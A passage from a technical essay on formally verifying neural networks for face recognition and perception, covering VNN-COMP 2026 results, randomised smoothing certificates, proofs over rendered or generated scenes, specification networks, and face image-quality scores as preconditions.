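The cosine contains a division and square roots, which the language lacks, but it does have multiplication. For a positive threshold *t*, "match" is equivalent to

P · Q ≥ 0 and (P · Q)² ≥ t² (P · P)(Q · Q)

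where P · Q is the top of the cosine fraction. Written out in VNN-LIB, each of these sums has 512 terms.

Version 2.0 also requires users to state which arithmetic a proof covers. Networks compute with rounded numbers, while many verifiers treat them as exact. A user who declares the inputs and outputs as "real" accepts that the result may not hold for the rounded version.

### What current tools can prove

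VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, had 3,618 problems in 30 benchmarks in 2026, and thirteen tools took part. A year earlier there were seven tools and 25 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues gives these results for the regular track, which had 3,373 of the problems:

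| Tool | Place | Solved | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool, included to show how many of the problems are easy.

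The winner solved 94% of the problems, but most of the networks were small. The standard image classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and took images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. Face embedding networks usually have tens of millions of parameters.

Parameter counts can mislead about how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark used VGGNet16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, more than most face models have. But it contributed only 18 problems, and some of them allowed just one pixel to change. When few pixels can change, far fewer neurons can switch on or off, which makes the proof easier. Another network had 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Proving that a face network withstands changes to all 12,544 pixels at once is a much harder problem than either.

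None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves faces. They also list a few without describing them, whose names suggest cruise control, traffic signs and aircraft. Two of these, "monotonic" and "isomorphic" ACAS Xu, appear to compare pairs of networks, as face matching would, but the ACAS Xu networks are tiny.

It helps to train a network with the proof in mind. The competition included six networks trained in this way, whose developers had first tried to verify 10,000 test images on each. "Certified accuracy" here is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves robustness. For the three narrower networks, the results were:

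| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Preparing for the larger change lowered ordinary accuracy on the same pictures by 26 percentage points. Across all six networks, 5% of the attempted proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

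The verifiers themselves have bugs. One new tool, Agate, returned 955 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, partly because of a last-minute programming error. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Certificates by majority vote

Randomised smoothing turns an existing network into a new system that adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. It does not analyse the network's interior, so it applies to networks of any size and design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method.

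The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at every pixel. If a proportion *p* of all possible noisy copies would vote "match", and *p* is more than a half, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the majority. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability *p*. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.64. At p = 0.99 the radius is 1.16.

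A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of votes can't change by much. The formula gives the smallest shift that could, in the worst case, reduce a majority to one half.

The system cannot run every noisy copy, so it estimates *p* from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and the user chooses its failure probability (*Robust Privacy*, 2026). The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, a permitted failure probability of one in 1,000 gives a lower limit on *p* of 0.9993 and a radius of 3.2σ. More noise increases the radius but makes faces harder to recognise.

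The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, so it does not cover a border gate that runs the original network once per traveller.

*Double Down on Defense* applies the formula to matching an altered query against a fixed reference, as face matching requires. It also adjusts the reference picture imperceptibly before publication so that more of the noisy queries match it, which increases the certified radius.

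A system can also average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) relies on an earlier result that, if each embedding has length 1, the average moves by at most about 0.8/σ per unit of change in the image. If two averaged embeddings are 0.894 apart and the system accepts distances up to 1.095, the match survives any change with an L2 size below 0.201σ/0.8, or about 0.25σ.

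A network can also have such a limit built in. *LipSim* (2023), a measure of how similar two pictures look, uses layers that never increase distances, so an embedding moves no further than its image does. If the embedding is too short to scale safely to length 1, the system gives no answer. For the pair in the example, the certified radius is then 0.201. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 112 by 112 image, is less than half a grey level per pixel.

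### Results for faces

Few certified results on faces concern matching. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) used smoothing on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Certified accuracy was 62.3% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 36.9% at a radius of 1.0. On a 112 by 112 image, the larger radius would allow a change of 2.3 grey levels at every pixel. These figures are for classification with a fixed list of labels, whereas a matching system has to handle people who were not in its training data.

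*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certified a network that estimates age from a photograph, requiring that the estimate move by no more than six years. Over 100 test images of 64 by 64 pixels, the average certified radius was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for an earlier method. The earlier method certified nothing on 59 of the images.

In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) applied smoothing to ArcFace and two other face recognition networks. They used an image generator, rather than direct pixel changes, to vary a face's pose, age, smile, glasses and apparent gender by amounts they judged would leave the person recognisable. Within those limits, certified accuracy on 500 generated faces was "remarkably low". But when they searched for changes to 5,000 faces that would cause misidentification,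 ArcFace still identified 84.9% correctly.

They conclude from this gap that stronger attacks could fool the networks. That may be true, but a missing certificate doesn't prove it, because the vote may have been too close to certify. The certificate also concerns the smoothed system, not the networks themselves.

Gallery size also affects robustness. When Pérez and colleagues increased the number of identities from 5,000 to a million, accuracy under attack fell from around 85% to around 70%. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) helps explain this. For a search that returns the candidate with the highest cosine similarity, its certified radius grows with the top candidate's lead over all the others, and enrolling more people can only shrink that lead.

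For one-to-one matching, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) cites one face recognition model with certified robustness to small changes.

### What such a proof is worth

Robustness is useful only in a system that also gives correct answers. If a network gave every photograph the same embedding, a verifier could easily prove that no change to an image would alter its decision, but the network would match everyone with everyone. An age estimator that always answered "35" would similarly have an unlimited certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the system's answer is both correct and provably robust.

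But a system that accepts some images and rejects others can't be robust at every image. Suppose that, for a fixed stored photograph, the system accepts an image *p*, rejects an image *q*, and is robust with radius ε at every image. As with the earlier chain of blended faces, we can join *p* to *q* by a line of blended images, each less than ε from the next. Since the system accepts *p*, it must accept each image in turn, including *q*, which contradicts the assumption that it rejects *q*.

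The claim is still false if the radius can differ from image to image. Some point on the line has accepted and rejected images arbitrarily close to it, so no positive radius works there. The argument also holds for real image files, which have only 256 levels per pixel, as long as the L∞ radius is at least one grey level.

One way out is to exempt decisions that were close to begin with. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a version called confidence-based robustness, which tolerates instability near the decision boundary. For face matching it could read:

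for every a, b and b′: if S(a, b) ≥ 0.6 and ‖b′ − b‖ ≤ ε, then S(a, b′) ≥ 0.4

A system can satisfy this rule for all images at once. The score may drop to 0.4 after one step, and the rule then does not constrain the next step, so the step-by-step argument from *p* to *q* fails. Global robustness with δ = 0.2 would be enough to prove that a system satisfies the rule. But a constant network also satisfies it, so accuracy needs a separate check.

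If photographs of two different people lie within ε of each other, no system can be both correct and robust at both of them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives an upper limit on certified accuracy from the errors that every classifier must make when classes overlap. Identical twins are one source of such overlap.

The more practical objection is that the proofs cover too little. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, call the usual approach "data as specification" because it requires the right answer only in a small neighbourhood of each labelled image. They tested its coverage on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One test image of a "1" was 0.53 away from the nearest training image in L∞ distance, but changing that training image by only 0.2 made the network classify it as an "8".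 No provable neighbourhood of the training image could therefore include the test image. None of the test images fell within the provable neighbourhood of any training image.

The problem should be worse for faces. In the earlier four-pixel example, a neighbourhood of Ann's picture large enough to include the picture of Ann under the lamp would also include Beth's. The specially trained networks in the competition were built for changes of 1 to 8 grey levels, and a neighbourhood that small would exclude both pictures.

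Geng and colleagues responded by defining regions by patterns of active neurons instead of pixel distance, and covered up to 84% of the test images. The older approach remains common. Two years later, Cordeiro and colleagues still described small regions around the training images as the usual stand-in for the inputs a network will meet, since nobody has a mathematical definition of those inputs.

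Another response is to use smoothing to certify each photograph as it arrives, instead of relying on the training images. A gate could then establish, up to a chosen failure probability, that no alteration below a certain size caused its verdict. This would help against someone who tampers with the image file. But if the gate has confused two people, the certificate means only that small changes to the image would not alter the mistaken verdict.

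Proofs about small pixel changes also do not account for how faces change between photographs. A turned head or ten years of aging can alter most of the pixels by far more than any certified radius. Some of the 2026 benchmarks have begun to replace pixel distance with limits on how far a camera moves or on the inputs to an image generator.

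## Proving properties over rendered or generated scenes

In the four-pixel example, switching on a lamp made every pixel of Ann's picture 60 levels brighter, and any neighbourhood large enough to include the brighter picture also included Beth's. Describing the change by its cause avoids this problem. If *l* is the brightness the lamp adds, Ann's possible pictures are

(100 + l, 120 + l, 140 + l, 160 + l)

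With *l* running from 0 to 60, this set contains both pictures of Ann and every picture in between. It doesn't contain Beth's picture, since no single number added to Ann's four pixels gives 110, 115, 150 and 150.

The same idea works for more realistic pictures. An engineer describes a scene by a few meaningful numbers, such as the angle of a head or the distance to a car. A renderer or a generative model (a network that produces images) turns these numbers into a picture. A verifier then tries to prove that the recognition system behaves properly for every value in a stated range.

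### Letting the scene supply the answer

Seshia and colleagues gave a general formula for semantic robustness, the requirement that similar scenes get similar answers. If R is the renderer, *s* and *s′* are two scene descriptions and *f* is the network, it requires that:

for every s and s′: if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Seshia and colleagues deliberately left open what makes two scenes similar, because researchers still had much to learn about which features a description needs and how rendering affects the network. A network can satisfy the formula without being accurate, as with robustness to pixel changes.

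Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, went further and put the right answer into the specification. They start from what an engineer would like to write for a system that has to detect pedestrians, and mark the two parts that nobody can fill in:

for every x in ?, Φ?(f(x))

These are the same two gaps as in face matching: which images count, and what the property Φ should require of the output for each one. A simulator supplies both parts. Let S be the set of its possible settings, g(s) the image it produces from settings *s*, and *p* the perception network. The specification becomes:

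for every s in S: Φ(s, p(g(s)))

The settings include the number of pedestrians and their positions, so Φ can require the network to report them all. The strictest version requires the network to recover every setting from the image, so that p(g(s)) = s, while a looser version allows an error of up to ε.

In their tiny demonstration, the "simulator" was a short script that drew obstacles as white pixels on a black image. The network had to signal a change of direction whenever an obstacle was in the bottom half. A general-purpose solver called z3 proved that it always did, taking 0.04 seconds for images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. Three other solvers failed to finish the largest case within an hour. The researchers counted 19,650 possible images of that size, few enough to test one by one, so the example shows how the method works but doesn't show a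 need for it.

The script was also easy to write as a logical formula for the solver, because the formula only had to state that each pixel was black or white. A realistic driving simulator is a huge program, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues left translating one into a formula to future work.

### A vehicle beside a lane line

Serrano and colleagues avoided that problem by training a small network, the decoder, to imitate the simulator, since verifiers can already analyse networks.

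Their scene was a car beside a lane line, described by two numbers: the distance *d* to the line in metres, and the yaw θ, the angle between the car's heading and the line. They collected 10,000 images in a driving simulator, cropped them, made them black and white and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. The decoder learned to draw such an image from *d* and θ. A second network, the one they wanted to verify, learned to estimate *d* from an image. Joined end to end, the two form a single network with two inputs and one output. If G is the decoder and P the estimator, the property is:

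for every d and θ in the cell: |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25

The correct answer, *d*, is one of the inputs, so nobody has to define what a distance of 1.6 metres looks like in pixels. The search also covers two dimensions instead of 256.

The researchers divided scenes with distances from 0.37 to 3 metres on one side of the line and yaws from −0.03 to 0.17 radians into a 20 by 20 grid. Each of the 400 cells spans about 13 centimetres and just over half a degree. For each cell, the solver dReal could return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. In a second experiment, about half of the training images had a break in the line. The researchers gave the decoder an extra input to control the break and raised the permitted error to half a metre.

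| Result | Intact line, error below 0.25 m | Line with a break, error below 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for the whole cell | 218 | 89 |
| Counterexample found | 56 | 88 |
| Undecided | 126 | 65 |
| Total cells | 400 | 242 |

The first experiment took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see where the estimator fails without studying images. In the first experiment, the estimator failed close to the line at negative yaws and about three metres away at positive yaws.

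A proved cell covers infinitely many scenes, but the first decoder draws only one picture of each. A real camera at the same distance and angle might record a shadow, a puddle or worn paint, and the proof covers none of those pictures. A counterexample may also come from an error in the decoder. If the decoder draws the line in slightly the wrong place, the estimator may give the right distance for the picture and still fail the test.

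### Turning a head

In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) applied the idea to faces. They examined whether networks that detect attributes such as baldness in the CelebA photographs change their answers when the head turns.

To describe the turn, they used a pair of networks. The encoder converts a photograph into a list of numbers, e₁, and its mirror image into another list, e₂. The decoder converts such lists back into pictures. The lists between the two are

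e = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α from 0 to 1

The decoder generates the original face at α = 0, its mirror image at α = 1, and the head at intermediate angles for values in between. The property is that the detector's output is the same for every α.

The verifiers described earlier have trouble with this path because they enclose the decoder's pictures in a convex set, which contains every pixel-by-pixel blend of its members. An equal blend of a face and its mirror image shows two faint faces on top of each other. If the detector gets this blend wrong, the proof fails, even though the decoder would never produce it.

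Mirman and colleagues' tool, ApproxLine, follows the path itself. A ReLU network bends a straight line only where one of its ReLUs switches on or off, so the path becomes a chain of straight segments. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. To limit this growth, the tool replaces groups of short, neighbouring segments with boxes, which are less exact but take less computation to track.

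In the paper's small worked example, one ReLU layer splits a chain of four segments into six. The tool puts five of them, together covering 60% of the path, into one box. After the last layer, the whole box is on the correct side of the decision, but the remaining segment has an end on the wrong side. The detector is therefore right on at least 60% of the path.

ApproxLine handled networks with nearly 100,000 neurons. It proved that the detectors for 32 of the 40 CelebA attributes were robust to flipping the head, and its bounds on probabilities could be tight, such as 0.83522 to 0.83528. Unlike estimates from random samples, these bounds are certain. But they assume that every point on the path is equally likely, and people facing a camera hold their heads at some angles more often than others.

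The corresponding property for one-to-one matching is easy to write. If *a* is the stored photograph and D the decoder:

for every α from 0 to 1: a matches D(e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁))

A proof would be useful only if the decoder generated images of the same person at every point on the path, and the formula does not require this.

### Generated scenes in the 2026 competition

Three of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe use scenes of some kind. The table shows the best result on each.

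| Benchmark | What varies | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle ahead, and four numbers that control the surroundings | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| LinearizeNN | An aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, and two numbers for the surroundings | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Metaroom | Position or angle of an indoor camera | 100 | 93 | 6 |

The first is named after conditional generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces an image of a road scene, up to 64 by 64 pixels, with a vehicle at a requested distance. The discriminator predicts whether the image is real and estimates the distance. The verifier treats the pair as one network and checks that the estimated distance stays within a slightly wider range than the requested distance.

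The designers meant this as a test of generative networks, and it has limited value as a test of perception. It involves no real photographs. A proof shows that two networks trained together are consistent with each other, and a counterexample doesn't show which one is wrong.

The LinearizeNN benchmark joins a generator to a network that steers an aircraft, and tools must check that the steering stays close to that of a simpler model. Nine tools solved all 60 problems under competition rules that allow at most six hours for a benchmark. In 2020, Serrano and colleagues' first experiment took more than eight days. The networks, properties and machines differ, but proofs over small generators have become much more practical.

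The Metaroom results are less impressive than they look because the movements are so small. The benchmark's examples are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, far less than a traveller moves while standing still at a border gate.

### Exact geometry for a moving camera

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) certified much larger camera movements, without using a learned generator. They assume the scene is flat, like a traffic sign or a runway. When a camera moves, the image of a flat surface changes by a homography, a transformation that follows exactly from the geometry of the two viewpoints.

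Suppose the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, and its focal length is *f* pixels. The pixel that lies *u* columns from the centre of the new image then shows what was previously at column

u₀ = f (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

With f = 100, u = 20 and a turn of 5 degrees, u₀ is 29.3. The new pixel is therefore a mixture of old columns 29 and 30. (The row shifts as well, by a similar formula.)

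As the camera turns, the brightness of each pixel follows a curve. The method samples the curve, fits straight lines above and below it, and then moves the lines outwards until they are guaranteed to enclose it. How far they must move depends on how fast the brightness can change. If brightness changes by at most 0.2 per degree and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, no point on the curve can differ from the nearest sample by more than 0.01. A verifier then uses the lines as bounds on its input.

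Durand and colleagues tried this on networks from earlier competitions, with 100 images from each dataset. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25% of the handwritten digits, 7% of the CIFAR-10 images and none of the traffic signs. The share of digits certified was 76% at 1 degree and zero at 10 degrees. The verifier ran out of time on 178 traffic-sign problems across all the types of movement, so the zero for traffic signs doesn't mean it found a failure for every sign.

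Durand and colleagues also examined a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified only 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The network had no robustness training, which they suggest as the next step.

Because faces aren't flat, turning the head hides part of one cheek behind the nose and brings an ear into view, and no homography can supply pixels that the original photograph lacked. But the homography for a camera that rotates in place is exact for scenes of any shape. The operator of a border gate could use it to prove that a slight error in aiming the camera would not have changed the decision on a particular photograph.

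### Landmarks

Face recognition systems correct for some camera movement by aligning the image to landmarks such as the eyes. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network that marks 23 landmarks on a parked aeroplane. Other software calculates the aeroplane's position and orientation from these points. Earlier methods checked each point separately, but Luo and Liu put a joint limit on the errors of all 23 because the calculation uses them together. The same reasoning would apply to the five landmarks used to align a face.

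Researchers pasted people and vehicles into photographs of aeroplanes. For each photograph, the set to be verified contained the original, one to four altered versions, and every blend of these pictures. With one object pasted beside the aeroplane and a loose limit on the errors, they verified 199 of 200 photographs, compared with 95 for an earlier method. With a limit ten times stricter, they verified only 10 of 97, although random tests had found no error above the limit in 86 of the 97. The number that actually meet the stricter limit is between 10 and 86, because the method works with a set of outputs larger than the real one and so can fail to verify properties that are true.

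Most of the blends show half-transparent people, which a camera wouldn't record, and the set doesn't include a person standing a metre further to the left. The proof therefore covers very few additional scenes, even though it covers infinitely many pictures.

### What the generator leaves out

Every proof in this section covers only the images that some formula or network can produce. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that a useful simulator's images must look enough like real ones and cover the variety of situations the system will face. Neither condition can be part of the proof, because stating it would again require defining which images are plausible.

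Researchers measure the fidelity of generated images with statistics. Serrano and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 for identical images. Their decoder's pictures scored 0.823 against the originals. They mention other measures for future use. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares real and generated images by the average and spread of a standard classifier's internal responses to them. Precision measures how realistic the generated images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images they cover.

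Such summary figures can hide a missing group. Suppose one traveller in 200 wears an eye patch and the generator never produces a face with one. Recall would fall by about half a percentage point. A proof over every generated face could still succeed, but it would not apply to those travellers. The verifier couldn't reveal the omission, because it searches for counterexamples only among generated faces.

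Greater realism makes the proof harder because the verifier has to analyse the generator together with the recognition network. Serrano and colleagues call the poor scaling of verification tools the main drawback of their method.

### Pose has units, identity does not

Engineers can check how a generator handles pose by photographing someone whose head is turned by 20 degrees, generating an image at the same angle and comparing the two. An angle has a unit and a zero point, and it means the same thing for every head. The direction and brightness of a lamp are just as easy to measure.

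Nobody has such a scale for identity. When Pérez and colleagues varied generated faces to test ArcFace, they set limits on how far each attribute could change by looking at the generator's pictures. The limits were 0.5 for pose, age and glasses, 0.8 for smiling and 0.2 for gender, in the generator's units. The certificates take these limits as given, so the claim that the person stays the same within them rests entirely on the researchers' judgement.

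A designer could instead build identity into the renderer, by giving each simulated person a list of numbers *i* for the shape and colouring of the face, separate from the pose and lighting *s*. That makes half of the missing specification easy to write:

for every i, s and s′: R(i, s) matches R(i, s′)

The other half would require that pictures of *i* and *j* never match if *i* and *j* differ. If the renderer and the embedding are both continuous, no system with a similarity threshold below 1 can satisfy this. With the same pose and lighting, the pictures become almost identical as *j* approaches *i*, so their similarity approaches 1 and the system declares a match. The designer would have to set a minimum difference between people, and no value is clearly right, since identical twins may differ from each other less than a single person changes in ten years.

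The inputs of a learned generator can also interfere with each other. Even in the lane experiment, Serrano and colleagues had to limit the size of one network during training so that the input for the broken line would not also change the viewpoint. Separating a person's identity from age, expression and weight is much harder.

Defenders of the method reply that it at least makes its assumption explicit. Serrano and colleagues describe their result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", and anyone who distrusts the decoder can examine it, measure it or train a better one. Ordinary testing also assumes that the test photographs resemble those the system will process in use, and it covers only those test photographs. Girard-Satabin and colleagues add that engineers can repeat a proof with several simulators if they all include the relevant settings, such as the number and positions of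 pedestrians.

This is a good reply for a camera moving past a flat sign, where the assumption is geometric and engineers can check it with a tape measure. It is less convincing for a learned decoder, which is another network without a specification. If the assumption is that a generated face still belongs to the same person, no instrument can test it, so someone has to show the pictures to people or run another recognition network on them.

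## Letting people, other networks or quality scores stand in for the definition

People can usually tell whether a picture shows a car, or whether two pictures show the same person, without defining "car" or "same person". Trained networks can do the same. An engineer can therefore skip the definition and require the system to match the judgments of people or another network. This makes the specification exact, but any mistakes in those judgments become part of it.

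### Changes that people tolerate

Hu and colleagues based their requirements for image classifiers on the rule that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's. People can recognise a car through a thick layer of frost, so the rule covers much larger changes than local robustness does.

The rule needs a scale for how much a picture has changed to the eye. Hu and colleagues combined two existing measures. The first, VSNR, is infinite when people can't see the change. The second, VIF, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It equals 1 for a perfect copy and exceeds 1 if the change improves the picture. The visual change, Δv, is then

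Δv = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1, and Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

A frosted picture with a VIF of 0.16 has a visual change of 0.84.

About 2,000 participants then looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers altered the pictures in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise, brightness and JPEG compression. For each kind of change, they took 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and had five people judge each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's performance dropped significantly. These points set the limits in two requirements:

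- **Correctness preservation:** on altered images with a visual change of at most t_c, the system is at least as accurate as on the originals.
- **Prediction preservation:** on altered images with a visual change of at most t_p, the system keeps its original answer at least as often as it does after minimal changes.

The second requirement doesn't need correct labels, because it only compares the system's answers with each other.

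For frost on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, t_c was 0.84 and t_p was 0.91. On the small, blurry CIFAR-10 images, both were 0.61. The limits therefore apply only to the kind of image tested, and a border gate would need a new experiment with faces.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. Under frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.6% to 99.1%. The worst result was a drop from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Under JPEG compression, one network ranked second of seven for preserving accuracy but last for keeping its answers unchanged.

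A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), covered 14 kinds of change and more than 7,000 participants. It found that the gap between people and networks was wider than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

Hu and colleagues check their requirements with a statistical test, although they call them "machine-verifiable". A program alters randomly chosen images, runs the classifier on them and counts the results. Both requirements are relative to the system's own performance, so a classifier that always answered "car" would pass them.

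### A second network inside the formula

A network can also act as the judge, and then a proof is possible. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network *f* that steers a car and has to slow down at stop signs. Instead of defining a stop sign in terms of pixels, they train a second network, *g*, to detect one, and write:

for every x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

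Xie and colleagues call *g* a specification network. A verifier can analyse both networks together, and the team needed only modest changes to an existing tool. They recommend training *g* on different data from *f*, and preferably giving it a different design, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks.

A specification network can also supply the precondition. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, usually does this badly for images unlike its training data. Limiting a property to images that the autoencoder reproduces well therefore keeps the verifier from returning random noise as a counterexample. When Xie and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the counterexamples they showed resembled digits, while those found without the autoencoder were often noise.

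Their experiments comprised 2,200 verification tasks on digits and German traffic signs:

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If *g* detects a class, *f* gives the same class | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved for every network |
| If the image resembles the training data, *f* is confident in its answer | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Two networks trained for the same task give nearly equal outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

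The networks were tiny. In the traffic-sign tasks that succeeded, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, and *f* had 36 neurons between its input and output. Nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties, which helps explain the many failures. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains the successes. But the first property would also be true if *g* never detected its sign, whatever *f* did, so someone has to test *g* on real signs before relying on the proof.

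For face matching, *g* could be a second matcher, which would fill the blank in the specification:

for every a and b satisfying P: f matches a and b if and only if g matches a and b

This version is too strict. Two separately trained networks almost never have exactly the same boundary between "match" and "no match", so the verifier would find pairs that score just above one threshold and just below the other. A more realistic version would exempt close calls, for example by requiring *f* to declare a match whenever *g*'s score is well above its threshold.

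Even then, the proof would show only that the two networks agree, not that they are correct. If both confuse the same twins, the property still holds for those pairs. If *g* is clearly the better matcher, the operator could install *g* instead, unless it is too slow for daily use. A large, slow *g* would be a better reference but would also make the proof harder.

### Reading the property from the network itself

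In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues avoided adding a whole second network. They studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes where the car should go next. Among other properties, they wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

A small classifier, called an input property characteriser, represents the condition "the road bends to the right". It was trained on images labelled by people, and its inputs are the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network rather than the pixels. The verifier can therefore skip all the earlier layers and search for neuron values for which the characteriser outputs a right bend and the network outputs far left, and the property holds if it finds none.

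Many combinations of neuron values would never occur on a real road. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the search to the ranges they had seen in the training data. If one neuron's values had run from −0.1 to 0.6, they assumed in the proof that its values would always stay in that range. Software in the car has to check this assumption for every new image and raise a warning when a value falls outside its range.

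With these assumptions, they proved the property about steering far left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight on a right bend, and suspected the network itself was the cause.

The proof also assumes that the characteriser is always right. If it isn't, Cheng and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it. They also require the network to behave safely on all the images used to train the characteriser. Suppose one image in ten shows a right bend and the characteriser misses 2% of these. Then γ is 0.002 and the guarantee is 99.8%. But the property concerns only the images that show a right bend, and for those the guarantee is 98%.

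For some properties, the method failed earlier. A characteriser for vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the network discarding information it doesn't need, so that information about those vehicles is gone by the last few layers.

The problem is worse in face matching. If a network gives two strangers nearly the same embedding, a characteriser that takes that embedding as input can't distinguish them, so it makes the same mistakes that the proof was meant to rule out.

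The activation patterns that Geng and colleagues used to cover more test images have a similar weakness. For each digit, the researchers looked for neurons that were on, or off, for nearly all the training images of that digit. A pattern might be "neuron 3 on, neuron 7 off, the others either way", and the specification requires the network to answer with that digit for every image that produces the pattern. If a badly written 7 produces the pattern for 1, the specification requires the answer "1".

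The method also needs many training images of each class. A newly enrolled traveller may have only one photograph, which is too little to show which neurons stay the same across pictures of that person.

### Is the photograph good enough?

Image-quality software offers a stand-in for the precondition. OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality) is a free program developed by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. According to *Face Image Quality Assessment*, it measures such things as focus, lighting and whether the eyes are open, and also gives a single score for the whole image. If *q* is that score, the precondition for a pair of photographs could be

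P(a, b): q(a) ≥ 50 and q(b) ≥ 50

with 50 as an example. Some quality requirements are already law. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Why Your Passport Photo Matters More Than You Think* (2026) points out that face images for the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers travellers at its borders, must comply with an international standard.

To evaluate a quality score, researchers discard the images it rates worst and measure how far the false non-match rate falls. *Face Image Quality* (Busch, 2026) reports that OFIQ did best on this measure in NIST's tests.

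The measure ignores false matches because, as NIST researchers quoted by Wayman (2021) explain, a high match score between two strangers should result only from similarity between their faces. A quality score for one image can't reflect that similarity, so sharp, well-lit photographs of identical twins meet the precondition and still produce a false match.

Even for missed matches, quality scores have become less useful. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had rated very low quality, and that filtering by OFIQ score "did not substantially reduce error rates". Retaking the photograph sometimes added time without improving quality much. The researchers still thought OFIQ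 could help choose the best of several images.

Tests by NIST, DHS and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, also show that poor image quality scores do not always predict matching failures, according to *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026).

Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* questions the DHS study's criteria, including the size of its dataset and the selection of systems.

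OFIQ can be the best available predictor of failure and still be a poor precondition, because failures are now so rare. Suppose a system misses 20 of 10,000 genuine pairs, an FNMR of 0.20%. A filter that discards the 500 pairs with the worst scores removes 10 of the 20 failures. It has halved the failures by discarding only 5% of the pairs, and the FNMR among the rest is 10/9,500, or about 0.11%. Yet 490 of the 500 discarded pairs would have matched correctly.

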